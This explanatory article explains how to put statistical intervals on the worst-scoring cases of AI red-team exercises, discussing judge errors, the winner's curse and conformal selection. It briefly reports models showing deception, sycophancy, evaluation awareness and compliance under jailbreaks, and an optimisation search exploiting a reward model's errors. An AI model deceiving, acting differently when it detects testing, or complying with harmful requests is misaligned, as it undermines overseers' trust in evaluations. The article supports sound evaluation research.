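# Intervals for the worst-scoring red-team cases: what selection-conditional conformal prediction corrects and what it does not

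## Why the worst-scoring cases look worse than they are

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out what harmful or unwanted behaviour it will produce. Developers and outside evaluators both do it, and they increasingly use other AI models to carry out the attacks. One exercise can yield thousands of conversations. Nobody reads them all, so the report tends to focus on the few cases that looked worst, such as the prompt that worked most often or the transcript with the highest severity score.

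Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any prediction of a score like these, good or bad, into an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. It needs only one fairly mild assumption about how the data arose. The ordinary form of the method fails for cases picked because they were extreme. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) is among the papers that adapt it to selected cases.

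### What a red-team exercise leaves behind

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, tests models in a common way. A researcher writes seed instructions, each describing a situation to test in plain language. For each instruction, an auditor model makes a plan and converses with the target model, simulating users and tools. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception or sycophancy, and the tool puts the most concerning transcripts first for a person to read. The pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's main behavioural audit is larger than the pilot. The notes *Automated Behavioral Audit* describe 2,300 sessions per model, from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 dimensions.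 That comes to about 69,000 scores for one model, and the largest of so many scores will usually be large partly by chance.

A red-team case is one prompt and the output or transcript that followed it. The pool is every case from the exercise, before anyone chooses which to report. Each case in the pool has a judge score, a cheap severity rating usually from a language model. A few cases also have an expert label, which is slow and expensive to get but is the rating evaluators trust. These cases are the labelled sample.

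Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge used in an experiment from an "oracle" criterion of success, which they suggest thinking of as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates the stated policy. Evaluators run the experiment to learn about the expert's ruling, and the judge is often a poor substitute for it.

Not every published figure singles out extremes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness (recognising that it is under test, and acting on that) on 43% of its audit transcripts. The judge's errors still affect this percentage, but it is calculated from all the transcripts rather than from ones chosen for their high scores.

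Still, there are good reasons to feature single failures. Red teamers often want what Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof", an example showing that a behaviour can occur, with no claim about how often. For rare harms, one failure also gives more evidence than a long run of successes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds between two hypotheses. Suppose a model does harm on either one prompt in 10,000 or half as many. In a test of 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs gives 0.038 bits, while finding one gives 0.963, about 25 times as much. For a test of that size, finding none becomes more informative than finding one when the higher of the two rates is above a little over one in 1,000, but the harms that worry red teamers most are often rarer. Reports will and should go on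 featuring the worst cases, but the number printed beside each one needs correcting.

### The winner's curse

If 1,000 prompts each draw a harmful answer 10% of the time and an evaluator tries each one ten times, the counts of harmful answers will differ by chance, even though no prompt is worse than any other. On average, about 349 prompts will draw no harmful answers, 387 will draw one, and 1.6 will draw five or more. The chance that at least one prompt draws five or more is about 80%. When one does, an evaluator who reports the highest-scoring prompt will report a rate of at least 50% for a prompt whose true rate is 10%.

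Adding an ordinary confidence interval does not fix the problem. The usual exact 95% interval for five successes in ten attempts runs from about 19% to 81%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The interval for four successes also excludes it, starting at about 12%. Across the whole list, the intervals contain the true rate for about 987 of the 1,000 prompts, which is better than the nominal 95%. But the 13 or so misses are exactly the prompts with four or more successes, at the top of the list. Someone who always reports only the highest-scoring prompt with its ordinary interval will therefore be wrong almost every time.

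Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because a result chosen for being extreme tends to overstate the true value behind it. Sorting is still useful. If ten of the 1,000 prompts instead succeed 40% of the time and the rest still succeed 10% of the time, about 5.3 prompts will reach five successes on average, of which 3.7 will come from the ten dangerous ones. The true success rate of that top group averages 31%, about three times the ordinary rate, but its observed rate averages 55%.

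The same thing happens when developers tune prompts on a benchmark and publish the winner's score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two questions: which candidate looked best on the items used for the search, and how well the procedure that chose it can be expected to perform on fresh items. The answers agree if there was no search but differ once the search reuses the test items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures this gap on three text-classification tasks with two small language models. The overstatement grew with the number of candidate prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of test items. For the best of 100 prompts on 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points of accuracy on one task. These measurements are of accuracy rather than harm, but the arithmetic of picking a maximum is the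 same.

Subtracting the expected overstatement requires an estimate of it, and the textbook formula assumes independent candidates. In those measurements, a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones because the prompts tended to succeed and fail on the same items. A correction that counted every candidate as independent was much too large. Red-team pools probably have the same problem, since many of their attacks are variants of one another. This is one reason a method that estimates the size of the errors from labelled data is appealing.

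Selection also weakens the evidence from a single failure. Kaur shows that a reproduced finding from a procedure with false-positive probability ε multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. But ε must describe the whole procedure that produced the finding, including the selection. If each of 1,000 harmless cases independently has a 1% chance of a false positive, there will be about ten false positives on average, and the chance of at least one exceeds 99.99%. Knowing only that such a pool contains a flagged case is therefore almost no evidence of the capability. Rerunning the chosen prompt from scratch restores much of the evidence's strength, because luck in the first ten tries doesn't affect the next ten.

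### Selection also picks the judge's mistakes

Fresh tries do nothing about a judge that misreads a certain kind of answer, because it will misread the next one too. Chouldechova and colleagues give the simplest version of the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The expected success rate, according to the judge, is then

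TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 1% of cases are real successes, and a judge recognises 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases, it will report a success rate of 5.85%. About 85% of the cases it flags will be harmless, so a report that takes its examples from the flagged cases will show mostly mistakes.

These mistakes cluster, and Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples from the jailbreaking literature (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse). A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both frequently misclassified Claude 2.1's characteristic safe way of responding as harmful, although this error was rare on other models. Another judge flagged answers that contained only a special marker, such as the one that ends a text. Sorting those pools by judge score would have put such answers near the top.

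The problem gets worse when judge scores also guide the search for new cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an example from Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project by Samvelyan and colleagues that evolved adversarial prompts by repeatedly mutating the ones that worked and keeping the best results. The project used a reward model, which is a model trained to score outputs, to decide which prompts had worked. The reward model began to classify safe responses as unsafe, so the search favoured the prompts that led to those responses, and the archive filled up with attacks that did not work. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats selection among outputs as a form of optimisation, like training a model's weights or rewriting its prompts. All three can exploit an evaluator's errors and raise the score without raising what it is meant to measure.

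For a single existing transcript, the output is fixed, so the only difficulty is that the judge's score may differ from the label an expert would give. Conformal prediction is a tool for bounding that label.

### Exchangeability

Experts cannot label 2,300 transcripts for every model, so they label some, and the evaluator uses those to infer how far the judge is likely to be off on the rest. This inference needs an assumption that links the labelled cases to each unlabelled one. Conformal prediction assumes that they are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if every permutation of them has the same joint distribution as the original sequence.

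Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. Draws without replacement from a finite collection are also exchangeable. For example, the second card dealt from a shuffled pack depends on the first, but all orders of the cards are equally likely.

In red teaming, an evaluator might draw 200 cases at random from a finite pool of 2,300, have experts label them, and then draw one more at random. Those 201 cases are exchangeable because the evaluator drew them at random, even if the pool is unusual or was filled by a biased process. If the experts instead label Monday's attacks and the report concerns Friday's, after the attackers have learned what works, no random draw makes the cases exchangeable.

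### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The method uses a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a proposed label fits the prediction for a case. The simplest choice is the absolute difference between the expert label and the judge score. The method is called "split" because the data used to build or tune the judge must be separate from the labelled sample, which serves only to measure the judge's errors.

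Here are nine invented cases, with severity on a scale from 0 to 10, in order of their nonconformity scores.

| Case | Judge score | Expert label | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| E | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| F | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| G | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| H | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| I | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

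A tenth case has a judge score of 6.0 and no expert label, and the evaluator wants an interval that contains the label with probability 80%. She adds infinity to the nine nonconformity scores as a worst-case stand-in for the tenth case's unknown score. She then takes the eighth smallest of the ten entries, since eight is 80% of ten. That entry is 1.8, so the interval is 6.0 plus or minus 1.8, or 4.2 to 7.8.

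With n labelled cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the entry at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, in the list with infinity included. In the example, which has nine labelled cases, the cutoff for 90% coverage is the ninth entry, 3.0. For 95% coverage it is the tenth entry, infinity, so the interval is the whole scale, which is valid but uninformative. A finite cutoff at 95% requires at least 19 labelled cases.

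To see why this works, suppose the expert does label the tenth case, so that there are ten real nonconformity scores. If the ten cases are exchangeable and the judge was fixed in advance, then the ten scores are exchangeable too. Barring ties, the tenth score is equally likely to have any rank, so it is among the lowest eight with probability exactly 8/10. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the eighth smallest of the other nine, which is the cutoff the evaluator used, so the label falls inside the interval with the same probability. Ties can only raise this probability.

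The coverage guarantee holds even if the judge is bad, though a bad judge produces large nonconformity scores and therefore wide intervals. The guarantee also doesn't require a normal distribution or a large sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that it is exact at every sample size, which is rare among methods that assume so little.

### What marginal coverage leaves open

The guarantee is marginal coverage, meaning that the interval contains the truth with the stated probability for a case drawn at random. This probability is an average over the random draws of both the labelled sample and the new case. If an evaluator reports the top 5% of a pool, all of those intervals could therefore miss the truth while overall coverage was still 90%, as long as about 94.7% of the remaining intervals contained it.

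That arrangement is extreme, but mild assumptions come close to it. Suppose expert severities and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the errors are independent of severity and average zero. With plenty of labelled cases, the 90% conformal interval settles at the judge score plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations of the error. This interval contains the expert label about 98% of the time for a case with an average judge score, but about one time in five for the highest-scoring of 1,000 cases. Under these assumptions, a case's expected severity is only half as far above the average as its judge score, so the intervals for the top-scoring cases are much too high.

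The proof assumed that the new case's nonconformity score was equally likely to take any rank. That assumption fails when somebody picks the case for its high judge score, because cases get high judge scores partly through large positive errors. The labelled sample still describes the judge's errors on cases in general. In the table, case I had both the highest judge score and the largest error, which is the pattern to expect, although one case doesn't prove it.

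Angelopoulos and colleagues call marginal coverage "insufficient" for problems where the interest lies in selected units, such as drug candidates shortlisted for follow-up study. Jin and Ren cite an analysis of real drug-discovery data by Jin and Candès, in which more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the answer "active" were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. In their own experiments, Jin and Ren also found selection rules under which marginal sets covered the selected units more often than the nominal rate.

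If an interval had the right coverage at every possible value of the judge score, and of whatever else is known about a case, that coverage would generally still hold after selection by any rule that uses only those features. Jin and Ren point out that no method can produce such an interval with finite length without further assumptions about the distribution. They aim for an intermediate guarantee, selection-conditional coverage, where the stated probability holds given that the case was selected. The rank argument would then have to use labelled cases that remain comparable with the reported case after selection. Can the argument be repaired this way for the worst-scoring cases of a red-team exercise? And do the conditions for the repair hold when attackers build the pool by learning from each success, and experts often label cases where the trouble seems greatest?

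## Deciding what the interval should cover

Before repairing the rank argument, an evaluator has to decide what the interval should cover. Suppose a report features one transcript with a judge score of 9 out of 10. Different readers will take it as evidence of how severe the transcript really is, whether the prompt would draw the same behaviour if run again, how often the model misbehaves, or the worst it could do. These are four different quantities. A transcript can be severe even though its prompt almost never works twice, and a model that rarely misbehaves may still be capable of very harmful behaviour.

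| Target | Kind of quantity | How to find it out | Can a conformal interval cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert label this output would get | Future measurement | Ask the expert | Yes |
| The chance that this prompt succeeds when run again | Fixed parameter | Estimate it from repeated runs | No, although it can cover the result of a stated number of new runs |
| The model's average rate over a distribution of tasks | Fixed parameter | Estimate it from a random sample of tasks | No |
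| The worst behaviour the system can show | Fixed property | No sample settles it | No |

### Outcomes and parameters

An outcome is something someone could observe, such as a label that an expert has not yet given. A parameter, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, describes the process behind the outcomes, and no single toss reveals it. The rank argument compares a missing outcome's nonconformity score with observed ones, but the labelled sample contains no observed parameters to rank a parameter against. Jin and Ren describe their targets as "random variables instead of parameters", and contrast them with the targets in the older literature on intervals after selection, which are mostly parameters of a statistical model.

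The distinction matters most for yes/no results. Suppose a prompt succeeds 30% of the time. A prediction for its next run that is right at least 90% of the time has to be "success or failure", because leaving out either outcome would make it wrong in at least 30% of runs. That prediction is valid but useless to an evaluator who wanted an interval around 30%.

If no prompt ever repeats exactly, she cannot get a precise interval for a prompt's chance of success from labelled results on other prompts without assuming something about how success rates vary between prompts. Barber (2020) proved this in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* In that setting, any method guaranteed to cover the chance of success under every distribution must also cover the yes/no result with the same probability. Its intervals therefore often have to stretch to 0 or 1, and their average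 length has a lower bound that more data does not reduce. This is because, when each prompt runs once, a pool where every prompt succeeds half the time looks just like a pool where half the prompts always succeed and the rest never do, so a valid interval has to allow for both.

According to *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), this obstacle arises when a case's score can take any value in some range. It does not arise when the scores fall into a countable set of groups, because cases then share a group and the group's success rate can be estimated. An evaluator can create such a group by running one prompt many times, then estimate its success rate as an ordinary proportion from fresh attempts.

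She can also replace the parameter with an outcome she can measure. If she runs each of 200 randomly drawn prompts 100 more times, she can record each prompt's share of successes in those 100 runs. A conformal interval can then cover the same measurement for another prompt from the same draw that she has not rerun. For a prompt with a true rate of 30%, the measured share has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so it is close to the true rate but not identical. Somebody has to judge the 20,000 extra answers this produces.

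No such method works for the worst behaviour a system can show, because no planned measurement would reveal it. A confirmed case sets a lower bound, since the system can behave at least that badly. Kaur separates this question of capability from questions about rates. If the behaviour is rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes the odds that the system is capable of it, however long the test runs. Any estimate of how much worse the unseen cases might be depends on assumptions about the tail of the distribution.

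### What the selection rule may use

In Jin and Ren's framework, the rule for selecting which cases to report may use the judge scores and any other recorded features of every case. It may also use the labelled sample, including the expert labels, as long as reordering the labelled cases would not change the selection. For example, an evaluator may compute ordinary conformal intervals first and then report only the cases whose intervals lie entirely above 7. The rule may not use the still-unmeasured expert label of a case that it might select.

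This condition is easy to break by accident. If one person reads Petri's top-ranked transcripts, chooses the ones she finds worst to feature, and later provides their expert labels, she has in effect selected on the labels.

Suppose again that severity and the judge's error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. With plenty of labelled cases, an evaluator can build an interval that contains the expert label 90% of the time at any given judge score, and so for cases chosen by judge score. If the expert instead reads all 1,000 cases and features the one she finds most severe, the same interval will contain her label only about one time in five. It will usually be too low, because it is centred below the judge score to allow for upward error by the judge, and that error averages zero for a case chosen by its label.

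Once the expert has labelled a case, no outcome is left to predict, so the report can print the label. Likewise, if experts label the 20 cases with the highest judge scores and the report features those they rated above 7, those outputs need no conformal interval for severity.

A different outcome may still be worth predicting, such as whether a second expert would agree. The first expert's label then replaces the judge score, and the labelled sample has to consist of cases that two experts rated independently. This is worth doing if experts often disagree, because selecting the highest of many noisy labels also leads to the winner's curse.

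If a colleague skims transcripts and marks some as worrying, the selection rule can use her marks as a feature, provided that she also skims the labelled cases in the same way and without seeing their labels. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell which labelled cases would also have been selected in the reported case's place, and the interval can't be built without knowing that.

### What an attack success rate estimates

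Reports often print an attack success rate beside their worst cases. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this rate estimates an underlying quantity, which researchers often leave undefined. A definition needs a criterion of success, a distribution of attack goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. It also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the model stays the same. Kaur makes a similar point about harm rates, which depend on the procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as the model.

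The rule for combining attempts can matter enormously. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 and another 0.31 against the same model. For the higher figure, the researchers had collected 392 responses per goal, picked the most promising one with a scoring model, and counted the goal as met if that response passed the judge. For the lower figure they had collected a single response per goal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

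1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Two equally effective methods could therefore score 1% and 98%, so we cannot tell from these scores whether one method was better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

They also sampled 50 responses to each of a set of harmful requests, without any attack, from a model that had been among the safest in an earlier study. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In the earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods scored 88% on that model, where one success in about 50 attempts was also enough to count. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of an attack's apparent strength may come simply from repeated attempts.

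The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many prompts will succeed at least once over many attempts. If a tenth of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, 10% succeed on a single attempt and 10% succeed at least once in 49. If every prompt instead succeeds a tenth of the time, the single-attempt rate is still 10%, but more than 99% of prompts succeed at least once in 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments. The single-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 across most of the model settings they tried, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose considerably, because more prompts had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

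For a headline case, "this attack works 98% of the time" could describe a prompt that fails on 99 of 100 runs. A conformal interval for the expert label of one output would not correct that misunderstanding. It would also not cover a model's average rate, which needs methods designed for parameters, with their own corrections if someone picked the model for its rank.

### Intervals for the judge's score

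An interval for a well-defined target can still be wrong if the evaluator uses a biased judge to measure it. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the expected measured attack success rate is 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Adding the true and false positives gives these rates if the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

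More data makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the judge's rate instead of the true one. With 10,000 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.59 to 0.61. It works well for the rate the judge would report on more prompts of the same kind, but it is far from the true rate of 0.50.

Conformal intervals have the same limitation. If the "expert labels" come from a stronger judge model, the guarantee covers that model's score, including any systematic error in it. Averaging several runs of a judge removes only the random variation between them.

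Averaging the scores of different judges helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Each judge also tended to misjudge the outputs that all the others had misjudged. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on such outputs, whereas it would have stayed at about 54% if the errors had been independent.

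The coin-flip result comes from a sample in which people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and accuracy over a whole pool would probably be higher. But an evaluator who reports the worst-scoring cases draws them from the flagged outputs, so the low figure is more relevant to her.

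Automated judges can understate harm as well as overstate it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated evaluator against human labels on 600 attacks on frontier models. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. With those error rates, a true success rate of 1% would appear as about 3%, and a true rate of 50% as about 39%. The evaluator would overstate true rates below about 9% and understate those above it. Its accuracy also varied by subject, with 11% of successes missed in one area and 33% in another. These figures may somewhat understate the evaluator's errors, because the team relabelled only the cases where it had disagreed with the humans, which could raise the agreement but not lower it.

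False alarms add up over repeated attempts at one goal, just as they do over a large pool. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures would mark 39.5% of goals as successful after 50 failed attempts each. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six common evaluators against human labels on two datasets, and the best of them wrongly flagged 5.8% of failures on one and 3.9% on the other. At 3.9%, 86% of goals would be marked as successful after 50 failed attempts each. Both calculations assume independent errors. Real judges tend to repeat a mistake on similar answers, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer goals.

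Nguyen and colleagues also asked one small model 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no attack. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model using a detailed rubric. An informal reading by one of the researchers put it at about 42%. An interval around any of the three automated figures would not have shown which to believe.

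### What the expert label should mean

An expert label removes the judge's error only after the evaluator has decided what the expert should rate. Researchers often skip this step. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the evaluating model.

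They then ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, compared with 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other according to human labels. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator had labelled as successes. One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another rated the second as more vulnerable, although only the latter difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as flagging refusals that mentioned a dangerous subject, and others came from different ideas of harm. The human labels are also only one person's reading of one guideline.

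Much of the disagreement is about whether a successful attack has to produce a good answer. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one kind of attack had a success rate of 96.0% when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. It ranked first of eight by the first measure and last by the second. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

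*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an answer succeeds only if it is relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. On three of four public benchmarks, the paper's automated evaluator reclassified between 22.1% and 51.0% of sampled successes as invalid. These verdicts are also judge scores. The evaluator accepted 42.2% of 154 answers that models had written to look harmful while being deliberately wrong, although the five alternatives accepted between 57.1% and 95.5%.

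Wu and colleagues present their standard as a complement to the others, since a model that tries to help with a harmful request has broken its policy even if its answer is wrong. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed this broader idea by rating how far the model had complied, so they could give a high severity score to instructions that would fail in practice. The same output could therefore get the top label under one guideline and count as a failure under the other without either expert making an error.

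The right labelling standard depends on the claim the report makes. If the claim is that the model's refusals are unreliable, the labels should record whether the model complied. Claiming that it gives attackers real help requires labels for whether its answers are correct and useful, made by people who know the subject well enough to check. The evaluator should write the guideline before the experts see any cases and use it for both the labelled sample and the reported cases. If the sample is labelled for compliance, the interval will cover compliance, even if the report describes it as something else.

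The labelling procedure has to match as well. A majority vote of three experts usually varies less than one expert's rating. If the labelled sample contains majority votes, the interval covers the majority vote that three such experts would give the reported case. The rating of a single expert who later checks the case may fall outside the interval more often than the stated error rate.

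## Choosing between a reliable list and an interval for each case

Suppose an evaluator has room in her report for 20 cases from a pool of 1,000. She needs conformal selection if she wants to claim that nearly all of the 20 are truly severe, because it produces a list and limits the share of false alarms in it. If she also wants to report how severe each case is, she needs an interval for each one that stays reliable after selection. Neither method can replace the other, although both compare judge scores with expert labels in the labelled sample.

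### A p-value for one case

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) treats the choice of cases as a series of hypothesis tests. The evaluator sets a severity threshold, such as 7 out of 10. For each unlabelled case, the null hypothesis is that the expert would rate it at or below the threshold. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the case goes on the list.

The evidence against the null hypothesis is a conformal p-value. With n labelled cases, a simple version that Jin and Ren use is

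p = (1 + number of mild labelled cases that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where "score" means the judge score. Suppose there are 199 labelled cases, and three of them are mild but score at least as high as the case in question. Then p = (1 + 3)/200 = 0.02. Severe labelled cases don't count towards the total, however high they score.

The chance that the 200th case is mild and also gets a p-value of 0.02 or less is at most 4/200. To see why, suppose the expert labels that case too. A mild case gets a p-value that low only if it is one of the four highest-scoring mild cases among the 200, and exchangeability makes each of the 200 equally likely to be the one that had no label.

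The guarantee limits only how often a case is both mild and flagged. It doesn't mean that a case with a p-value of 0.02 has a 2% chance of being mild, or even that only 2% of mild cases get p-values this low, as would be true in a textbook test. In an example from Jin and Candès, more than 9% of mild cases get a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the evaluator flags every case with a p-value of 0.02 or less in a pool of 1,000, she may flag up to 20 mild cases on average. That would be tolerable if she flagged 200 cases in total, but if she flagged only 25, most could be false alarms.

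### From p-values to a list

The cut-off therefore has to depend on how many cases pass it. Jin and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. Let m be the number of unlabelled cases and q the share of false alarms the evaluator will tolerate. The procedure finds the largest k for which at least k cases have p-values no greater than qk/m, and lists those cases. If the cut-off were fixed at qk/m, at most m × qk/m = qk mild cases would pass it on average, which is a share q of a list of k.

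This argument is only heuristic, since the data determine the cut-off and all the p-values depend on the same labelled sample. Jin and Candès prove that the false discovery rate, the expected share of mild cases on the list, is still at most q (an empty list counts as having no false alarms). Their proof covers independent draws, and a second version covers exchangeable cases. The evaluator must choose the severity threshold without using the labelled sample.

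When the threshold is the same for every case, a higher judge score never gives a higher p-value. The list is then always the top of the judge's ranking, and the method only sets its length. The list can be too long for a short report. With 199 labelled cases, this version of the p-value can't go below 1/200, or 0.005. With 1,000 unlabelled cases and q = 10%, a case with that p-value can only be included in a list of at least 50, so the method returns either 50 or more cases or none. A list of 20 requires p-values of 0.002 or less, and therefore at least 499 labelled cases.

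Ordinary conformal prediction cannot produce a reliable list, as Jin and Candès found with the drug data mentioned earlier. Only about 3% of the compounds were active against HIV. At a nominal error rate of 1%, more than 35% of the compounds whose prediction set contained only "active" were inactive, and at a nominal 10%, about 80% were. Across all compounds, the sets had almost exactly the stated coverage, but most contained both answers and so couldn't be wrong.

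Conformal selection with q = 10% listed about 26 of some 8,000 test compounds on average, and 9.6% of the listed compounds were inactive. But the lists contained only about 8% of the active compounds. With q = 50%, the lists grew to about 240 compounds and contained 41% of the active ones. A reliable list can therefore leave out most of the severe cases, so an evaluator shouldn't present it as complete.

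If she is more worried about the cases she leaves out, she can reverse the sign of the outcome. Jin and Candès point out that this limits the share of high-risk cases among those that a screening step filters out. In red teaming, it would limit the share of severe transcripts among those that nobody will read.

If the judge is too weak, conformal selection will rarely produce a usable list. In the earlier example of a yes/no judge, about 85% of flagged cases were harmless, and nothing in the judge's output distinguished them from the rest. With plenty of labelled cases and q = 10%, conformal selection would correctly return an empty list almost every time.

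### What it means for the reported intervals to hold

A false discovery rate also treats all false alarms alike. With a threshold of 7, a case the expert would rate 6.9 counts as much as one she would rate 0. Readers who care about the difference need intervals, and there are several ways to define reliability for intervals after selection.

Write S for the set of cases that the selection rule picks, Cⱼ for the interval reported for case j, and Yⱼ for its expert label. Selection-conditional coverage at level 1 − α means that

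P(Yⱼ is in Cⱼ, given that j is in S) ≥ 1 − α.

A stricter version also conditions on the exact set of cases selected, so the probability holds among the occasions on which the rule picks, say, cases 12, 40 and 77 and no others. An intermediate version conditions instead on the number of cases selected.

The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their labels, again counting an empty report as zero. Simultaneous coverage, which is much more demanding, means that with probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the report contains its label. If twenty 90% intervals missed independently, all twenty would contain their labels in only about 12% of reports.

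| Sentence in the report | Guarantee it needs | What a 90% level still allows |
|---|---|---|
| "These 20 cases are truly severe" | False discovery rate | Mild cases make up as much as 10% of such lists on average |
| "This case is at least this severe" | Selection-conditional coverage, with a one-sided interval | The bound is too high for up to 10% of cases selected this way |
| "Nearly all of these 20 intervals hold" | False coverage rate | Two of the 20 miss on average, possibly including the most prominent |
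| "All 20 intervals hold" | Simultaneous coverage | At least one interval misses in up to 10% of reports |

The first sentence in the table is stronger than its guarantee justifies. A more accurate wording would be "we expect about nine in ten of the cases on lists like this to be truly severe".

### Which guarantees imply which

Jin and Ren prove that coverage given the exact selected set implies coverage given selection, because the second is an average of the first over all the sets that contain the case. They also prove that coverage given the exact set, or given the number of cases selected, keeps the false coverage rate at or below α.

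Coverage given selection does not by itself keep the false coverage rate at or below α. Jin and Ren give a counterexample with two cases and α = 10%. The rule selects both cases 9 times in 11, only the first 1 time in 11, and only the second 1 time in 11. When it selects both, each interval contains every possible value, so neither can miss. When it selects one, the interval is empty, so it always misses. Each case is selected 10 times in 11, and its interval misses in 1 of those 10, so its coverage given selection is exactly 90%. But in 2 reports out of 11 the only interval is wrong, so the false coverage rate is about 18%.

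Nobody would report those intervals, but the discrepancy has a realistic cause. The false coverage rate weights every report equally, regardless of length, so it rises when errors concentrate in short reports. This can't happen if the number of reported cases, K, is fixed. The expected number of misses is then at most αK, and dividing by K gives a false coverage rate of at most α. Coverage given selection is therefore enough to control the false coverage rate for a report that always features the 20 highest judge scores.

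It is also enough when a fixed rule decides on each case separately, such as "report every case with a judge score above 8", and the cases are independent draws from one distribution. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) uses a marginal false coverage rate, which is the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of reported intervals. Under such a rule, this rate equals the chance that an interval misses given that its case was selected. The paper shows that the ordinary false coverage rate equals the marginal rate multiplied by the probability of reporting at least one interval, so the ordinary rate is never larger.

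That last factor is also why a low false coverage rate can be misleading when there is only one candidate. If an evaluator features the case in one report out of ten and its interval is wrong in every one of those reports, the false coverage rate is still only 10%. As Jin and Ren note, any interval with ordinary marginal coverage controls the false coverage rate for a single case, so controlling that rate does not correct for selection there.

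Even coverage given the exact set doesn't guarantee the same coverage at each rank within that set. In the earlier model of normally distributed severities and judge errors, suppose an evaluator with plenty of labelled cases reports the top 20 of 1,000. Each gets an interval of "judge score plus or minus a margin", with the margin set so that 90% of the top 20 are covered. The interval for the highest-scoring case will miss about 30% of the time, because that case's error is usually large even compared with the rest of the top 20. If the report leads with the worst case, the selection rule for its interval should be "the highest judge score", even if the other 19 also appear.

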